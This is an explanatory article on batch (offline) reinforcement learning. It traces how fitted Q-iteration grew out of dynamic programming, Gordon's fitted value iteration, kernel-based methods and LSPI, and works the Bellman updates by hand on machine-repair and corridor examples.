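# Batch reinforcement learning: how fitted Q-iteration arose and what it assumed about data

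## What is batch reinforcement learning, and what does the learner have to work with?

Batch reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a decision rule from a fixed set of recorded experience. In most reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes what follows, adjusts and acts again, but a batch learner does not gather new experience as it learns. The records can be almost anything that shows decisions and their consequences, such as a hospital's treatment histories, a factory controller's log or the clicks of people using a website.

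Fitted Q-iteration, the field's central method, turns this problem into a series of ordinary regressions. It uses ideas from dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for problems whose rules the planner already knows.

### States, actions and policies

At each moment the decision maker is in a *state*, picks an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, gives a medical example. The state is the patient's temperature, blood pressure and EKG signal. An action might be an injection of 10 mg of amoxicillin, and the reward might be +10 if the infection has subsided by the next day.

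A *Markov decision process* formalizes this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one of the same size.

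The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A patient's chart that omits drug allergies is not a state in this sense, and Farahmand notes that a decision maker who sees only part of the state may have to look at past observations too. Batch learning relies heavily on the Markov assumption because it lets the learner split a long record into single steps and treat each step as a complete piece of evidence.

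Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how much more data a learner can need when it ignores states. Suppose the records come from someone who chose between two actions by coin flip, and the learner wants to estimate how well some fixed rule would do. One approach is to reweight whole histories by how well they agree with the rule. Each step contributes a factor of 2 to the weight, and over twenty steps only about one history in a million agrees throughout. But if the process has just one state, a modest number of records is enough, because every action sequence passes through that state.

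A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Its *return*, the expected discounted sum of rewards, measures how good it is. In the problems covered here, at least one policy has the highest possible return from every starting state.

### The Q-function and the Bellman update

The *Q-function* of a policy gives, for each state s and action a, the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-function, Q\*, assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards. With Q\* alone, a learner can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. A policy that does this with any Q-function is *greedy* with respect to it. Szepesvári (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for MDPs*, points out that knowing only the best expected return from each state is less useful, because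 choosing an action then also requires the reward function and the transition probabilities. A batch learner has neither, which is a good reason to work with Q.

Q\* satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best next action.

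The equation has Q\* on both sides, so it does not give Q\* directly. But the right-hand side is defined for any Q-function, including a bad guess. The *Bellman update* puts a guess Q into the right-hand side and takes the result as the new guess, and value iteration repeats this update.

Take a machine that is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 1 and wears it out. Running a worn one earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. A repair earns nothing and leaves the machine good. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess of zero everywhere, the updates go like this:

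| Round | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 2.71 | 3.09 |
| Limit (Q\*) | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.46 | 4.74 |

After one round, the greedy policy runs the worn machine, because running it gives a reward of 0.2 and repairing it gives none. Each round extends the planning horizon by one step, so round 1 plans for a single step, which is too short for a repair to help. From round 2 on, the greedy policy correctly chooses repair, although at round 10 the values are still at least a third short of their limits.

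Why do the updates settle down? Take any two Q-functions and let d be the largest gap between them at any state-action pair. Now update both. The reward term is the same in both and cancels, which leaves γ times an average of differences between two maxima. In any state the two maxima differ by at most d, because no pair of entries differs by more. An average of such differences is also at most d. So the gap after the update is at most γd. An operation that pulls any two inputs together like this is a *contraction*. Since the update leaves Q\* unchanged, comparing a guess with Q\* shows that the error shrinks at least by the factor γ every round:

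largest error after k rounds ≤ γᵏ × largest error at the start

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use this to bound the number of rounds needed. Bringing the largest error down to ε takes at most 1/(1 − γ) times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the starting error to ε. For the machine, 47 rounds are enough for an accuracy of 0.05. The formula does not include the number of states or actions.

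This result requires the planner to compute the average over next states, which takes the transition probabilities. It also requires an update at every state-action pair, including those with obviously bad actions, because the proof bounds the *largest* error. A learner that has only a fixed set of records can't do either exactly.

### The batch problem

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem much as it is stated today. The learner receives a finite set of *four-tuples* (later usually called *transitions*), each containing a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. It does not interact with the system and has no model of the dynamics or the rewards. From the four-tuples alone, it must produce a policy as close to optimal as possible. Ernst et al. called this "batch mode" because the algorithm may use a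 set of any size to produce its policy in a single step, whereas an online algorithm produces a sequence of policies as experience comes in.

They also wrote that they made no particular assumption about how the set was generated, so it could come from one long trajectory or many short episodes. A learner that acts live can build a batch by storing its transitions, and someone with a simulator can build one by sampling from it. Because any set of four-tuples qualifies, a batch can also be useless for learning.

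Recent theory makes stricter assumptions about the data. Chen and colleagues assume that the state-action pairs are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. Jiang and Xie make the same assumption and call it a simplification, because consecutive steps of a real trajectory depend on each other.

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the recorded actions. It need not be written down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert demonstrations, random behaviour, logs from a production controller and human decisions of mixed quality among the possible sources of a dataset.

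Sascha Lange, Thomas Gabel and Martin Riedmiller, in a 2012 survey chapter called *Batch Reinforcement Learning*, divided the whole business into three phases:

1. Collect transitions, by any sampling strategy.
2. Learn the best possible policy from those transitions.
3. Apply the policy, without improving it further.

Only the second phase is part of the learning problem. Exploration, which means deliberately trying uncertain actions to see what happens, takes place entirely in the first phase, where the learner may have had no say. Lange and colleagues called this strict separation "pure" batch learning. In "growing" batch learning, the learner collects more data between rounds of learning.

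### Why keep the data?

The natural comparison is with online Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989 that also aims at Q\* without a model. After each single transition (s, a, r, s′) it makes a small correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In classic Q-learning, the step size α sets how far the old value moves towards the new evidence, and the algorithm then discards the transition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats classic Q-learning and fitted Q-iteration as opposite extremes of one general algorithm. Q-learning stores one transition at a time and takes one small step on each, while fitted Q-iteration keeps a whole set of transitions and fits its Q-function to them as closely as it can before starting the next iteration.

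A learner that throws transitions away wastes information. Suppose it runs a good machine while it still values the worn state at zero, and estimates that running earns about 1. Later it learns that a worn machine is worth repairing. Its estimate for running a good machine should then rise at once, but it stays the same until the learner runs a good machine again. If the learner had stored the old transition, it could have recomputed the estimate without running the machine again.

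Correcting Q-values one at a time can also be unstable. In a table, a correction changes only one entry, but with a neural network or any other formula that generalises across states, correcting the value of one state-action pair also changes the values of others, possibly including those the next correction will use as its target. Batch methods avoid this problem by keeping the old Q-function fixed while they fit the new one, although Ernst and colleagues still saw the values diverge to infinity with some regression methods.

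Trials can also cost money or cause harm. A robot cannot crash thousands of times, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts it, and a network controller cannot overload a working backbone to learn about routing. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a recommendation system cannot keep showing people bad recommendations to learn what they dislike. Much of the success of reinforcement learning has come from simulators, where a mistake wastes only computation. But Jiang and Xie point out that in many of the applications people care about, the environment includes patients, students or customers, and nobody has an accurate simulator of them. Logs of normal operation can be collected without changing how people make decisions.

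### The best policy the data allow

An online learner that stores its values in a table will find the optimal policy if it can keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. A batch learner has no such guarantee. Ernst and colleagues noted that a finite sample does not determine an optimal policy exactly, except under very special conditions, so they aimed for an approximation. Lange and colleagues redefined the goal as the best policy the learner can derive from the given transitions. Levine and colleagues described the goal similarly in 2020, and added that if the dataset has no transitions from the high-reward parts of the problem, the learner may be unable to discover those parts.

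If the plant's operators had never repaired the machine, the log would contain only two kinds of transition: running a good machine, which earns 1 and leaves it worn, and running a worn machine, which earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Starting with a good machine, running it forever is worth 2.8, while the best policy is worth 5.26. The learner could not work out the second value from this log, however much it computed, because the log has no data on what a repair does.

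If the log also contains one entry in which somebody repaired a worn machine, it contains every transition of the best cycle, even if no operator ever ran the whole cycle. Unlike a learner that copies the operators, a batch reinforcement learner can join steps from different days and different people into behaviour that nobody recorded, and the result can be better than anything in the log.

Batch reinforcement learning has usually been called "offline reinforcement learning" since about 2020, though Chen and colleagues still give both names. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" because "batch" can also mean a portion of data that an algorithm uses before fetching another.

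### What the learner must take on trust

Jiang and Xie write that guarantees in batch reinforcement learning depend largely on the quality and quantity of the dataset, and also on what the learner's class of candidate functions can express. Every batch method therefore has to assume something about all three, whether or not its inventors state the assumption.

What the learner can learn depends partly on which transitions the batch contains. The plant without repairs is the extreme case, where adding ten more years of the same data to the log would not help.

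The number of recorded transitions also matters. In the machine as described, one recorded repair is enough to show what repairs do. But if one repair in ten failed and the log held only a single, failed repair, repairing would appear worthless. The Bellman update requires an average over the possible next states, and each recorded transition provides only one sample of them, so the learner needs enough samples for the errors to average out.

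The last is what the regression can represent. A table is enough for two states and two actions, but with continuous measurements such as a patient's blood pressure, the learner must fit a model that fills in the values between the recorded points, and any such model rules out some Q-functions. For example, a regression that adds a score for the state to a score for the action ranks the actions in the same order in every state. On the machine, it can only recommend always running or always repairing, so it cannot learn the right policy, which is to run when the machine is good and repair when it is worn, however long the log is.

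## Where did the idea of fitting values to stored samples come from?

Researchers in optimal control and machine learning developed fitted Q-iteration over about forty years. The repeated update came from dynamic programming. Later work mostly reduced what the update required, first by replacing the table of values with a formula and then by replacing the known model with recorded transitions.

### Replacing the table with a formula

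Value iteration has to store its values, and a table of them soon becomes too large. A controller that reads six measurements, each rounded to one of 100 levels, has 10¹² possible states. Buşoniu, De Schutter and Babuška conclude in *Approximate dynamic programming and reinforcement learning* that, in practice, dynamic programming has to use approximation when the variables are continuous.

In 1963 Richard Bellman, Robert Kalaba and Bella Kotkin published a technique that stored a polynomial instead of a table of values. In each round they computed the updated values at a few chosen points, fitted a polynomial to them, and kept only its coefficients. A cubic polynomial in six variables has 84 coefficients. They could then compute any value needed in the next round from the polynomial.

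Fitted Q-iteration repeats the same cycle of updating and fitting. But Bellman and his colleagues were solving allocation problems, in which the planner knows what every division of the resources will yield. Ernst and colleagues noted in 2005 that this line of work, which continued into the 1990s, assumed that every element of the control problem was known.

### Separating the update from the fit

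Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, gave the cycle the name "fitted value iteration" and treated its two halves as separate operations. If T is the Bellman update and M is the fitting method, one round is

new Q = M( T( Q ) )

The purpose was to save computation, since applying T to every state of a large problem takes too long even once. If M uses the updated values at only a few hundred sample states, the planner needs to compute the update only at those states. In *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, Gordon also bounded the error of the result when M can closely represent the optimal Q-function and fitting never widens the largest gap between two functions. The second condition guarantees that the rounds converge.

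Gordon also showed that an algorithm that is approximate for one environment can be exact for another. Suppose M predicts the value of a state by averaging the values of its three nearest sample states. This average is the expected value of moving at random from that state to one of the three, each with equal probability. Fitted value iteration with nearest neighbours therefore exactly solves a smaller problem whose only states are the samples. How good the answer is depends on how closely the smaller problem resembles the original one.

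Gordon's method still required a full model. Its training examples pair a state s with the target

max over a of E[ r + γ · V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the best expected return from s. To compute this target, the planner needs the expected outcome of every action in s, and a log usually records only one. Even one recorded outcome per action would not be enough, because the maximum is outside the average. Suppose each of two actions pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both are worth 0.5, so the better one is worth 0.5 too. But the larger of two single outcomes is 1 three times out of four, so on average it puts the value at 0.75.

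Writing the update for Q instead of V moves the maximum inside the average, so the target r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) can be computed from one recorded transition. For a fixed Q, the average of this target over possible outcomes is exactly the Bellman update. A single target may be far off, but regression over many targets averages out the noise.

Gordon's terms can confuse modern readers. He called a problem "offline" if the learner had a full model, and "online" if it had to find things out by acting. *Online Fitted Reinforcement Learning* (Gordon, 1995) extended his techniques to problems without a model, but the learner in that paper gathered its own data as it went.

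Gordon also found that the learned values can oscillate when the learner's current estimates determine which data it gathers. In one of his examples, the learner chooses between two paths, whose final steps cost 1 and 2 on average. The fitting method forces both final steps to share one value. The learner more often takes whichever path looks better, so the shared value falls towards 1 when it favours the first path and rises towards 2 when it favours the second. The two paths always look equally good on average, so luck keeps switching the learner between them and the value oscillates forever. Gordon proved that the oscillation stops if the learner explores with the same fixed policy throughout. The two steps then appear in the data in constant proportions, as they automatically do in a fixed batch.

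### Using recorded transitions instead of a model

Ormoneit and Sen (2002), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the model with recorded transitions. To estimate the value of an action in some state, their method looks up the recorded transitions in which somebody took that action and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to those that started nearby:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ κ(s, sᵢ) · [ rᵢ + γ · V(s′ᵢ) ]

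V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The sum covers only the transitions with action a. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2016) describe the weights in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A *kernel* k gives each recorded start state sᵢ a score that depends on its distance from s divided by a *bandwidth* τ. The weight κ(s, sᵢ) is that score divided by the sum of the scores for action a, so the weights for each action add up to one. With a small bandwidth, only the recorded states close to s get much weight.

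Suppose the plant from the earlier example now measures its machine's wear on a scale from 0 to 1, and the log has four records:

| Wear before | Action | Reward | Wear after | Final value of the state after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | run | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5.50 |
| 0.5 | run | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.29 |
| 0.9 | run | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.29 |
| 0.8 | repair | 0 | 0.1 | 5.88 |

Suppose the kernel is the bell-shaped exp(−d²/2τ²), where d is the distance and τ = 0.2. In the estimate of the value of running the machine at wear 0.4, the three records of running get normalized weights of 0.260, 0.705 and 0.035. If all values start at zero, the first estimate is 0.260 × 1.0 + 0.705 × 0.6 + 0.035 × 0.2, or about 0.69.

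The next round needs V only at the states where the recorded transitions ended, which are wear levels 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.1. The values of these states depend only on the same four values, so the learner has four equations in four unknowns, even though wear can take infinitely many levels. In general there is one unknown for each recorded transition. *Deep Episodic Value Iteration for Model-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses a neural network to learn the similarity measure, relies on the same property.

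The last column of the table gives the solution with γ = 0.9. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one, averaging cannot widen a gap between two sets of values. Each round is therefore still a contraction, and the learner reaches the same four numbers from any starting guess. It can use them to evaluate any wear level, including ones not in the log. At wear 0.6, running is worth 5.28 and repairing 5.29, so the learner repairs.

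The four-state problem is one of Gordon's "different environments", built this time from data. The log implicitly contains a model in which running at wear 0.4 leads to wear 0.4 with probability 0.260, 0.8 with probability 0.705 and 1.0 with probability 0.035.

The log contains only one repair, so that record gets a weight of 1 at every wear level, however distant. The learner therefore treats a repair at wear 0.1 as having exactly the same effect as the recorded repair at wear 0.8. This is harmless here, but nothing in the calculation shows when it is harmful.

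### What the consistency result required

Ormoneit and Sen proved that their method is *consistent*. As Barreto and colleagues state the result, the probability that the method chooses a suboptimal action goes to zero as the number of transitions for every action goes to infinity and the bandwidth shrinks at an "admissible" rate.

Local averaging requires rewards and transition probabilities to change smoothly with the state, because nearby records are informative only if nearby states behave alike. A machine that fails abruptly at wear 0.7 would violate this condition, and averaging records from both sides of 0.7 would blur the jump.

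The bandwidth τ must shrink as the batch grows, because a fixed bandwidth always mixes in somewhat different states. But it must shrink slowly enough that the number of records within reach keeps growing, so that noise averages out. If the state consists of d measurements, that number is roughly proportional to n·τᵈ, where n is the size of the batch. With six measurements, halving the bandwidth takes 64 times as much data to keep the same number of records within reach.

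The analysis also assumes that transitions are independent, which consecutive steps of one trajectory are not. The start states for each action must fill the state space, or some regions will remain far from the nearest records however long the log grows. Logs from a competent operator are very different, because they contain few repairs of new machines.

Ormoneit and Sen noted that neural networks and other parametric methods lacked the guarantee their own method had. They also found that every approach to estimating values has a bias, typically larger than in a comparable regression problem. This is partly because each V(s′) is the largest of several noisy averages, which tends to be too high, and the excess enters the next round's targets. More data for each action reduce the noise and therefore the excess, but with a finite batch some usually remains.

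The method also requires a lot of computation. It needs a weight for every pair of an end state and a recorded start state, so 50,000 transitions require 2.5 billion weights. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this may explain why few people adopted the method despite its guarantees. Their own algorithm compresses the implicit model to a fixed number of artificial states.

Ormoneit and Glynn, in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems*, developed a version of the kernel method for minimising long-run average cost and applied it to choosing investment portfolios. Kernel smoothing remains an active research topic. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees, but for a learner that gathers its own data.

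### Solving for the value of one policy at a time

Another group of methods started from *policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960. Policy iteration computes a policy's Q-function completely, switches to the greedy policy for that Q-function, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Value iteration instead improves its values a little in each round.

When the policy is fixed, the Bellman equation has no maximum over actions, so it is linear. Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto used this in their 1996 method, *least-squares temporal-difference learning* (LSTD), which estimates a policy's values from recorded transitions by solving one set of linear equations. The method has no step size to tune and makes full use of every transition. Justin Boyan extended it in 2002 and noted that the equations amount to a compressed model of the process.

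LSTD evaluates a policy but does not help to find a better one, because it learns V, and without a model V alone is not enough to choose actions. Its data must also come from the policy under evaluation, so every new policy needs a new batch. Lagoudakis and Parr solved both problems in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2003) by learning Q instead. They had published a first version, *Model-Free Least Squares Policy Iteration*, in 2001.

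Their Q-function is a weighted sum of *features*, which are fixed functions of the state and action that the designer picks:

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀw

Here φ(s, a) is the list of feature values and w the list of weights to learn. To find w for a policy π, start with a guess v for the weights. Each recorded transition then provides a regression target,

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · φ(s′ᵢ, π(s′ᵢ))ᵀv

where π(s′ᵢ) is the action that π would take next, whatever the person in the log did. Ordinary least squares picks the w that satisfies

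Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) · [ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀw − yᵢ ] = 0

One could now use w as the next guess and run the regression again, as fitted Q-iteration does. But if the process settles, it settles where the regression returns the weights it started with, so one can set v = w and solve directly. Collecting the terms with w on the left gives

A w = b

A = Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) · [ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − γ · φ(s′ᵢ, π(s′ᵢ)) ]ᵀ

b = Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) · rᵢ

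With k features, A is a k × k matrix regardless of batch size. If the target contained a maximum over actions, w would appear inside the maximum and the equations would not be linear.

The policy appears in these formulas only as π(s′ᵢ), so the same batch can be used to evaluate every policy in turn. Lagoudakis and Parr named the evaluation step LSTDQ and the whole loop *least-squares policy iteration* (LSPI).

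The machine with only two states, good and worn, shows how this works. Take a log with one record of each action in each state, and one feature per state-action pair, so that the weights are simply the four Q-values. For the policy that always runs the machine, the equations are:

- Q(good, run) = 1 + 0.9 · Q(worn, run)
- Q(worn, run) = 0.2 + 0.9 · Q(worn, run)
- Q(good, repair) = 0.9 · Q(good, run)
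- Q(worn, repair) = 0.9 · Q(good, run)

The solution is 2.8, 2, 2.52 and 2.52. Repairing a worn machine has a higher value than running it, so the greedy policy now repairs when the machine is worn. For the new policy, Q(worn, repair) replaces Q(worn, run) on the right-hand side of the first two equations, and the records don't change. The solution is now 5.26, 4.46, 4.74 and 4.74, which is Q\*. Solving a small linear system twice gave the values that value iteration approaches over dozens of rounds.

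If the log contained no repairs, the rows of A for repairing would be zero, and the equations would not determine the value of a repair. Lagoudakis and Parr mention a standard remedy for a matrix that cannot yet be inverted, which is to add a small constant to its diagonal. Here that would set the value of repairing to zero. If the plant recorded costs as negative rewards, repairing would then look like the best action even though nobody had tried it.

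### How much the batch matters to LSPI

Lagoudakis and Parr wrote that LSPI can use data from "any reasonable sampling distribution", and they discussed what makes one reasonable. When the features cannot represent the true Q-function exactly, the least-squares fit is closer where the batch has more records. Reweighting the records can correct this if the learner can estimate how often each state-action pair occurs. They considered it a more serious problem that a batch may contain no records of some important states, because reweighting cannot fix that. They hoped to treat collecting new samples as a learning problem in its own right.

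LSPI's guarantee also depends on the batch. If every policy's estimated Q-function is within ε of its true one at every state-action pair, including pairs missing from the batch, then the values LSPI eventually produces are within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of optimal. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 180ε. The theorem does not show when a batch permits such accurate estimates.

A fixed batch keeps the weighting of approximation errors the same as the policy changes, a benefit that matches Gordon's finding. Daphne Koller and Parr built a chain of four states on which LSTD-style evaluation swings between two bad policies, "always left" and "always right". Lagoudakis and Parr say this happens because the approximation weights its errors by how often the current policy visits each state, so the weights shift with every new policy. LSPI, with the same three features repeated for each action and a single batch of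 random moves, usually found the best policy in four or five iterations.

Their largest experiment was a simulated bicycle. The learner had to keep it upright and ride to a target 1 km away, starting at a right angle to the target's direction. Every hundredth of a second it chose one of five actions, such as turning the handlebars or shifting the rider's weight. The Q-function had 20 features for each action, so it had 100 weights in all.

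Lagoudakis and Parr collected the batch by taking random actions. They began each episode near the starting position and stopped it after at most 20 steps, a fifth of a second of riding. Longer random rides filled the batch with useless records, because the bicycle spent most of the time in a fall it could not recover from. They also added a reward for getting closer to the target and one based on the change in the bicycle's tilt, because the short episodes usually ended before a crash.

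Policies learned from 5,000 such episodes, at most about 17 minutes of riding, reached the target about 95% of the time and kept the bicycle upright for an average of about 70,000 steps out of a possible 72,000. LSPI typically converged in six to eight iterations, and some runs produced excellent policies from only 500 episodes. The paper's transition counts do not quite agree, since it gives 60,000 for 5,000 episodes but 10,000 for 500.

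Q-learning, with the same features and the same kind of data as LSPI, never reached the target, even with 100 passes over the stored transitions, though in several runs it kept the bicycle upright for the full time. On an easier task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, Q-learning with repeated passes did better than LSPI. Lagoudakis and Parr attributed this to the pendulum features all being on a similar scale, unlike the bicycle's. So the bicycle result partly reflects how sensitive Q-learning is to its features and step sizes. It also reflects a carefully prepared batch, since a simulator could put the bicycle back upright thousands of times and the experimenters knew which records to leave out.

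### The algorithm and its name

In *Iteratively Extending Time Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel approached the problem from optimal control. They argued that existing methods could not make full use of modern regression. Methods that built a model usually divided the state space into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Methods without a model learned from one transition at a time, so they could not use regression methods that need the whole dataset at once.

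Their algorithm starts by fitting a function to the recorded rewards, which gives the Q-function for a planning horizon of one step. In every later round, it computes a new target for each transition and runs the regression again on the full set. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the previous fit. Each round extends the horizon by one step, which explains the paper's title. This is the complete fitted Q-iteration algorithm, though the paper doesn't use that name.

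The 2003 paper does not cite Gordon, Ormoneit and Sen, or LSPI, so Ernst and colleagues may well have reached the algorithm independently. In 2005 they wrote that the idea of approximating the Q-function through a series of supervised learning problems "may already be found in Ormoneit and Sen". They said they had chosen the name "fitted Q iteration" to mark the algorithm as a reinforcement learning version of Gordon's fitted value iteration.

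Fitted Q-iteration takes its growing horizon from Bellman's dynamic programming, and the polynomial method had already replaced the table of values with a fitted function. Gordon separated the update from the fit, which lets the designer change the regression method without changing the rest of the algorithm. The word "fitted" in the name also comes from his work. Ormoneit and Sen had already computed the update from recorded transitions, but their method handled only discrete actions, with a separate average for each. Ernst and colleagues treated the action as an input to the regression and allowed any regression method.

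LSPI is more a relative of fitted Q-iteration than a predecessor. Both learn Q without a model and reuse one batch in every iteration, but LSPI solves for one policy's values at a time and depends on linear features. Ernst and colleagues compared LSTD to fitted Q-iteration with linear regression on a problem that has only one action. With one action there is no maximisation, and if the repeated regression converges, it reaches the weights that LSTD finds in one step.

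Fitted Q-iteration dropped most of the conditions its predecessors had placed on their data. In 2003 Ernst and colleagues wrote that without assumptions about the regression method and the sampling, nothing can be said about whether the policy approaches the optimal one as data accumulate. They added that it trivially does if the regression can approximate every Q-function in the sequence as closely as desired and the sample, as it grows, contains every state-action pair infinitely often. They called for research into weaker conditions. Even an endless log cannot meet their sampling condition when the state is a continuous measurement such as wear or speed, because there are more possible states than a list can contain, so nearly all of them will never appear.

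## How does fitted Q-iteration work, step by step?

Fitted Q-iteration takes a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′), a regression method and a discount factor γ. Ernst and colleagues set out the steps in 2005, and people still use them in the same form:

1. Start with a Q-function Q₀ that is zero for every state and action.
2. In round N, compute a target for each transition: yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · max over a′ of Q_{N−1}(s′ᵢ, a′). If the transition ended the episode, the target is just rᵢ.
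3. Run the regression with the pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) as inputs and the targets yᵢ as outputs. The fitted function is Q_N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.
5. Return the greedy policy for the last Q_N.

Only the targets change from round to round. In round 1 they are the recorded rewards, because Q₀ is zero. Each fit affects the next regression only through the targets, so each regression can start from scratch and use a simpler or more detailed model than the one before.

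The state and action can both be inputs to one regression, or the user can split the batch by action and fit a separate model to each part. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) fits separate models for three actions in the use of a machine that takes over the work of a child's heart or lungs. Each is a gradient-boosted tree model, which sums the predictions of many small trees. The first fit uses only the rewards, and ten rounds of updates follow.

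*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes each round as Q_N = Π(T(Q_{N−1})), where T is the Bellman update and Π is a projection onto the function class. The result is the member of the class closest to the updated function, as measured by the squared difference averaged over the batch's distribution. A poor fit therefore adds little to this average where the batch has few records.

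### A corridor with three cells

Ernst and colleagues introduced the algorithm with a test problem called "Left or Right". A point moves along a line that runs from 0 to 10. Each action shifts it by 2 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward is 100 for leaving the line on the right, 50 for leaving on the left, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor γ is 0.75.

A noiseless version with three cells is small enough to work through by hand. Moving left out of cell 1 gives a reward of 50, and moving right out of cell 3 gives a reward of 100. The batch has one record of each action in each cell, and a table with one entry per record serves as the regression.

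| Cell, action | Reward | Next cell | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 50 | outside | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1, right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 2, left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37.50 | 37.50 | 42.19 |
| 2, right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 3, left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 3, right | 100 | outside | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In round 2, the record of moving right from cell 2 gets the target 0 + 0.75 × 100 = 75, because the best value in cell 3 is now 100. In round 3, the record of moving right from cell 1 gets 0.75 × 75 = 56.25. This is more than the 50 for leaving on the left, so the best action in cell 1 changes from left to right. In round 4, the value of moving left from cell 2 changes because it depends on the new value of cell 1. Round 5 and all later rounds give the same numbers as round 4.

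Whether the best action in cell 1 changes from left to right depends on the discount factor. Leaving on the right from cell 1 takes three moves, so the reward of 100 is multiplied by γ². With γ = 0.7 it would be worth 49, and the best action would stay left.

The flip also comes in the round when the planning horizon reaches three moves. Q₁ is the expected reward of a single move. If Q_{N−1} is the best expected return over N − 1 moves, the update adds the reward of one earlier move to the discounted best return over the moves that remain, which gives the best expected return over N moves. With real data, each Q_N only approximates this return, because the regression has to estimate it from the batch.

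The algorithm returns a policy that uses the last Q-function, Q_N, for every move. This suits problems with no fixed end, although the best plan for exactly N moves would use Q_N for the first move, Q_{N−1} for the next and so on down to Q₁. For problems that end after H steps, Jamieson's *Fitted Q-Iteration* describes a version that runs one regression per step, working backwards from the last step, and keeps all H fits. The number of rounds is then fixed at H, whereas in the discounted problem it is a tuning parameter.

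### When to stop

Ernst and colleagues give a bound for choosing the number of rounds in advance. If no reward is larger than B in absolute value, the policy that is greedy for the exact N-step Q-function falls short of the optimal return by at most

2γᴺB / (1 − γ)²

In the corridor, B is 100, and the bound drops below 1 only at round 29, although the values stopped changing after four rounds. The bound is even looser when γ is closer to 1. In another problem from Ernst and colleagues, a car has to climb a hill and γ is 0.95. They ran 50 rounds, at which point the bound is about 62, even though no policy can earn more than 1.

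The bound also covers only the error from stopping early. It assumes that the fitted Q_N is close to the exact Q_N, which more rounds do not ensure.

Another option is to stop when Q_N and Q_{N−1} are nearly the same. Ernst and colleagues point out that this may never happen, because the sequence doesn't converge with some regression methods. The rule can also end a run too soon. On the hill problem, the change between rounds shrank at first, then grew from round 5 until it peaked at round 19. The early changes were small because most of the recorded states were near the bottom of the hill, where every value stays at zero until the horizon is long enough to include the reward at the top.

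### Why one outcome per record can be enough

So far every move in the corridor has had a fixed result. Now suppose the floor in cell 2 is slippery, so that a move to the right reaches cell 3 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in cell 2. In round 2, a record of a successful move gets the target 75 and a record of a slip gets 0. The exact update is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 0 = 60, which is not the target of any single record. But least-squares regression must give identical inputs the same prediction, and the mean of their targets minimizes the total squared error. If eight of ten recorded moves to the right from cell 2 succeeded, the regression predicts 60.

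Ten records will often include seven or nine successes instead. The typical error of the mean is about 9.5 with ten records and just under 1 with a thousand. When the state is continuous and no two records share the same state, the regression can reduce noise only by grouping or smoothing nearby records.

This works because the previous Q-function stays fixed during the regression. The learner could instead search directly for a function that agrees with its own Bellman update, by minimising the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) with the same Q in both. Jamieson explains that the expected value of this squared difference is the error the learner wants to reduce plus the variance of the targets, which also depends on Q. The search therefore favours functions that make the targets less variable, whether or not those functions are correct.

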